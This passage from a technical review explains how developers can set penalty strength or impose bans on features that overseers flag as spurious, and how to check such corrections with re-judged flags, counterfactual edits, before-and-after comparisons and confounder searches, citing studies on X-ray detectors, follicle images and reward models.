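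Even a small share of exceptions can cause many errors over a long run. If 1% of rounds are exceptions and there are ten groups, the limit on the error rate of the algorithm that deletes rules approaches 10%. Sabato also describes a method whose error rate approaches 1% on randomly drawn examples, but it is not computationally efficient.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* drops the assumption about groups. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee with a perfect teacher. A learner that makes more than d mistakes must have met at least one exception, so a simple policy is to start again from nothing each time this happens. With k exceptions, this policy leads to at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes, and for some problems no algorithm can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. For d = 10 and k = 10, these bounds are 120 and 98. Each exception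 can therefore add almost as many mistakes as learning the whole task again.

A teacher's errors do less harm to learners that receive only labels. The best limit on their mistakes is k plus terms that grow with d and with the square root of kd, so over a long run each wrong label adds about one mistake. But feature feedback can make d far smaller. The paper gives a problem with infinitely many yes-or-no features, one of which is the label. A learner with feature feedback identifies that feature after one mistake, whereas a learner with only labels may keep making mistakes forever. How many mistakes a teacher's errors cause depends on the problem, and the researchers leave open which of its properties matter.

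### When a hard ban is the better choice

The penalty rule comes close to a ban when a surviving confounder would be very harmful. With p = 0.2 and c = 100, λ is 400 and the model keeps only 0.25% of the original weight. The expected loss is 0.0499, against 0.05 for a ban, and a ban is easier to set up and explain. If the developer also has a poor estimate of p, the ban may well be the better choice.

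Law and ethics can require a ban for reasons unrelated to expected error. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, from December 2012, insurers could not charge men and women different premiums for the same cover under new contracts. Sex helps predict how long a customer will live, so the penalty rule would treat a flag on it as false, set p near 1 and make λ almost zero, which is the opposite of what the court required. Some opponents of using race in kidney formulas likewise object to it however well it predicts. In such cases, the developer should apply the ban first, then choose the penalties for the remaining features.

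Estimating the effect of a forbidden feature would be a mistake, because skewed training data can inflate the estimate. Kumar and colleagues expected race, gender and religion to have no effect on whether an online comment is toxic. When they made the link between race and toxicity very strong in the training data, their estimate of the effect of race rose to 0.27. A system that accepted this estimate would let the model use race because the data were skewed. If the law sets a feature's effect at zero, the developer should enter that value instead of an estimate.

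A ban is also easier to verify. With λ = 4, the toy model keeps a fifth of the weight on z, which could still change the decision for somebody near a threshold. If a recorded input is banned, changing only that input must leave the output exactly the same, and an auditor can test this one person at a time.

That test covers only direct use of the feature. A rule meant to stop any influence of sex or race also has to cover features that can stand in for them, and each additional ban may remove relevant information. A ban can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, as when the cancer model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants. Those who want the ban may accept that harm, but they need to know how large it is.

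## Checking a correction before relying on it

A developer has to measure to find out how much harm a ban does or what value p should take in the penalty rule. The four checks below catch different mistakes, so a correction can pass one and fail another. The first two need no retraining, so they are listed first.

| Check | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a random sample of flags again, with more evidence | False flags due to haste or missing information | Misconceptions that the old and new judges share |
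| Edit the flagged feature and ask whether the correct answer changes | False flags on features that determine the answer | False flags on features that only help to predict it |
| Compare the model before and after, by group and on changed data | False flags that cost accuracy, side effects, and corrections that do nothing | Anything that the test data do not contain |
| Search for confounders that nobody named | Missed confounders | Confounders that people cannot see or describe |

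### Judging a sample of flags again

Suppose a developer draws 50 flags at random, and new judges overturn 10 of them. The estimated false-flag rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Under the penalty rule with equal costs, the suggested λ is 4, but values from about 2 to 8 are also compatible with the sample. In the toy model, this uncertainty adds little error. If the true rate is 33%, a developer who chose λ = 4 has an expected error 0.004 above the minimum, compared with 0.027 for a hard ban. With 200 flags and the same overturn rate, the range for λ would narrow to about 3 to 6.

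If the judges overturn none of the 50, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, that result supports a λ of at least 13, but not an unlimited λ.

The new judges also make mistakes. Suppose they overturn 90% of false flags but also 10% of correct ones. If p is the share of flags that are false, they overturn 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) of all flags. An overturn rate of 20% then means that p is 0.125, not 0.2, and λ rises from 4 to 7. The developer can estimate the judges' error rates by testing them on features whose status is known.

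The new judges need what the first overseers lacked, such as examples of the feature in context and a description of where the model will be used. They should not see the original verdict or the model's explanation, because either could anchor their judgment. Preferably, they should also have different training from the first overseers.

Checking a sample of flagged features cannot reveal confounders that nobody flagged. The developer can also check 50 unflagged features chosen at random, but if 5% of unflagged features are confounders, there is an 8% chance that the sample contains none.

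### Editing the flagged feature

A developer can also change the flagged feature in real inputs and ask fresh judges whether the correct answer has changed. Joshi and colleagues did this on a small scale when they estimated how necessary negation and word overlap were to the correct answer.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where judges could answer this question easily. To test whether chemicals are toxic, researchers count follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in images of rat ovaries. They distinguish "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are also usually larger, and in a dataset of 1,507 images, size alone gives the right answer 82% of the time. If an edit enlarges a primordial follicle without changing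 its cell layers, a biologist will still call it primordial, so the edit test supports flagging size.

But the flag could still be false. Follicles grow as they develop, so size may keep predicting their type in new images, which would make it a relevant feature. The flag is right if the model will be used on follicles that break this pattern, for instance because a chemical has changed their size. The edit test shows whether a feature determines the answer. To say whether the feature will predict the answer in practice, the judges need to know where the model will be used. But if changing only the flagged feature changes the correct answer, the flag is false.

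That conclusion holds only if the edit changed nothing else, and editing tools often change other things too. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) warns that an instruction to change one feature of a person can also change their gender or race. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used an existing tool to remove a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray. The tool also removed the drain doctors had inserted to treat it, because the two usually appear together in the data. Their own tool takes one mask for the area to change and another for the area to keep, so the user has to know in advance which features need protecting.

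Rewriting text causes similar problems. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits of this kind intractable and uses approximations written by a language model instead. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how to cancel some of the errors when measuring what a reward model responds to. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

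Rewriting twice works if the side effects of an edit are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Length could break the first condition: if lengthening an answer adds facts and shortening it removes them, the comparison will count the value of those facts as an effect of length.

People who write the edits by hand have a different weakness, because they change only the features that occur to them. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something", which follows from a description of the scene. An editor can make it contradict the description by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, they have in effect falsely flagged the numbers, and a model trained on the edited sentences can learn that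 numbers do not matter.

In their experiments, models trained on edits that only inserted words scored 55.0% on test edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Training on the hand-written edits also worsened existing biases towards word overlap and negation. A developer who uses edits only for testing avoids this harm, although features that nobody edits remain untested.

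### Comparing the model before and after

The comparison needs test data that nobody consulted while choosing the flags or λ, because gains on development data can vanish on new data. Both versions of the model should answer the same cases, so that only the cases on which they differ affect the result. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the old version alone is right on 40 and the new version alone is right on 25. Measured accuracy is then 1.5 points lower after the correction, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

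The developer should also compare the versions separately for each combination of the correct answer and the suspected confounder. Some of these groups are tiny. In the X-ray data that Pérez-García and colleagues used, only 16 test images showed a chest drain but no collapsed lung, and an accuracy measured on 16 images can have a standard error of 12 points. They made 628 more by editing out the collapsed lung and keeping the drain. They also removed the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays of infected patients, leaving the markings that showed where each image came from. They then tested two detectors for each condition:

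| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, trained on positive and negative images from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, trained on images from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on data where drains usually mean a collapsed lung | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on other data and also taught to outline the lung damage and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

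A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would choose the first COVID-19 detector, which calls almost every edited image positive. The second does reasonably well on the same images, so poor editing cannot be the main reason the first one fails. A correct flag can produce the same pattern, but these detectors were trained on different data, so the results do not measure the effect of a flag. The developer needs both columns, because none of the edited images show the disease and a model that always answered "no" would score 100% on them.

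If accuracy improves, the developer should check that the gain came from what was flagged, since arbitrary and random masks produced similar gains in earlier experiments. As a control, the developer can train another model with the same number of flags, assigned at random. Ying, Hase and Bansal ran this control in *VISFIS* (2022) on models that answer questions about pictures. On computer-generated scenes whose common answers differed from those in training, their method raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% with correct masks but lowered it to 33.3% with random ones, so correct masks can help because of what they mark.

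The comparison should include features that nobody flagged, in case the correction has affected them. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including one towards length. Rewriting the answers twice suggested that the length bias had shrunk by less than a simple comparison of long and short answers implied, and that the new model may have begun to penalise complex answers.

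### Searching for confounders that nobody named

Explanations would be most useful if they could reveal a confounder that nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by training image classifiers to depend on a planted text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them that the classifier might rely on a confounder. The table shows the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on one.

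| What participants saw | Not told about possible confounders | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| How strongly named concepts influenced the model | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less willing to recommend the classifier, but the typical participant remained undecided. Only participants who had been warned and saw the concepts tended to reject it. The concept-based method can measure a concept only after somebody has named it, so its success does not extend to unnamed confounders.

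Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it, so an overseer might correct a model unnecessarily. Neither heatmaps nor concepts reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown confounders.

Even a clear heatmap may not persuade people to reject a faulty model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), heatmaps highlighted a planted background, and most participants noticed that the model was using the wrong part of the image. Yet the median rating of the faulty model was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, and some of the 54 participants still recommended it. Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because those models' predictions were visibly wrong.

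People may do better if they start from the model's errors. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed 26 non-experts images from a single class, with those the model got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other. Participants completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." A program split the images by whether they matched each phrase and displayed a score for how well the split separated the errors from the correct predictions. The system then retrained the model's last layer to do well on both matching and non-matching images. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset.

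| Training | Bird type: worst group | Bird type: average | Blond hair: worst group | Blond hair: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| No feedback, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Feedback, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Feedback, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |

Feedback improved worst-group accuracy in both tasks, but on the bird task the average participant raised it by only about six points and lowered average accuracy by 12. On the hair-colour task, balancing the classes achieved much of the gain without any feedback. The results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers used each participant's best phrase, as measured by worst-group accuracy. A developer would already need to know the groups to choose phrases that way.

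Lee and colleagues also used the system themselves on ImageNet and found 31 groups of images on which a standard model did badly, such as sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. But knowing where a model fails does not prove that a confounder is the cause, because a picture of a car with a sliding door, for example, may have two reasonable labels.

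Some participants wrote phrases that were too general, such as "birds", and some noticed only large, obvious objects. Nobody could describe the faint traces of hospital equipment that Zech and colleagues found across X-rays. The method also requires errors to examine, and the model may make very few if a confounder matches the label in every available image.

Bender and colleagues create the missing exceptions. A program edits each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a judge says whether the feature that should determine the answer has changed. If the classifier switches from "primordial" to "growing" only because the follicle got bigger, the judge will notice, even if it hadn't suspected size beforehand. The researchers then add the edited image to the training data with its original label. On the follicles, accuracy averaged over the four combinations of size and type rose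 from 65.9% to 83.9%.

The method depends on both the judge and the editor. In most of the experiments, the judge was a second model trained on data without the confounder, which a developer would not normally have. Human judges also improved the model in a test on artificial images of squares, but a judge who answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. In another test on such images, correction raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, but accuracy did not improve with two of three older editing programs.

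### Why a clean explanation is weak evidence

If the revision method trained the model to produce heatmaps that avoid the confounder, a developer who sees such a heatmap after the correction has confirmed only that the training worked on the heatmap. In the clothing experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, explanations improved much more than accuracy did.

Ying and colleagues tested whether "right reasons" scores, measured on ordinary data, could predict which models would do well on changed data. One score was a model's accuracy when it was given only the regions that people considered important. Another was how often its answer stayed the same when unimportant regions changed, and a third was its confidence when it was given only unimportant regions. The table shows how well each score predicted accuracy on the computer-generated scenes with different common answers.

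| Measured on ordinary data | Correlation with accuracy on changed data |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.863 |
| Accuracy from important regions only | 0.333 |
| Same answer when unimportant regions change | 0.157 |
| Confidence from unimportant regions only | 0.021 |
| Ordinary accuracy and all three scores together | 0.852 |

The scores added no information beyond ordinary accuracy. The combined figure is slightly lower because the researchers set the weights on 90 models and tested them on 10 others, so the uninformative scores only added noise.

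They also studied whether models were more accurate when their explanations resembled people's. For individual questions, this was true only if the explanation was faithful, meaning it reflected what the model actually used. They tested faithfulness by removing the highlighted regions, or keeping only those, and measuring the change in the model's confidence. When an explanation was highly faithful and closely matched a person's, the answer was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% when it was faithful but did not match at all. When explanations were unfaithful, their resemblance to people's was almost unrelated to accuracy.

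Ordinary accuracy is not a safe substitute for testing on changed data either, as the two COVID-19 detectors show. The 0.863 correlation comes from models of the same design tested under one kind of change.

### Keeping, softening or withdrawing the correction

The penalty rule makes λ proportional to the odds that a flag is right, so each new piece of evidence multiplies λ by the same factor as the odds. Suppose λ is 4, and accuracy on changed data rises by an amount three times as likely if the flag is right as if it is wrong. Then λ becomes 12, and the toy model keeps 8% of the original weight. If the result is instead eight times as likely when the flag is wrong, λ falls from 4 to 0.5, and the model keeps two-thirds of the weight. In a neural network, the developer can use these factors to adjust the current penalty.

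The factors have to come from experience. A developer can run the same checks on planted confounders and on features known to be relevant, and count how often each result occurs. For a single flag, the decision is then:

- **Keep** the correction if fresh judges uphold the flag, and accuracy on changed data rises by more than the margin of error without an unacceptable loss in any group. A fall in ordinary accuracy is not enough reason to withdraw it.
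- **Soften** it if the judges disagree, the results are within the margin of error, or some groups gain while others lose. The new strength should follow the revised odds and the cost of each mistake.
- **Withdraw** it if a clean edit to the flagged feature changes the correct answer, if accuracy on changed data clearly falls, or if random flags work just as well.

A ban required by law stays in place whatever the checks show, and the results measure how much it worsens the model's performance. If the search finds a new confounder, the developer should flag it and repeat the comparison for the earlier corrections too, because fixing one shortcut can change how much the others matter.
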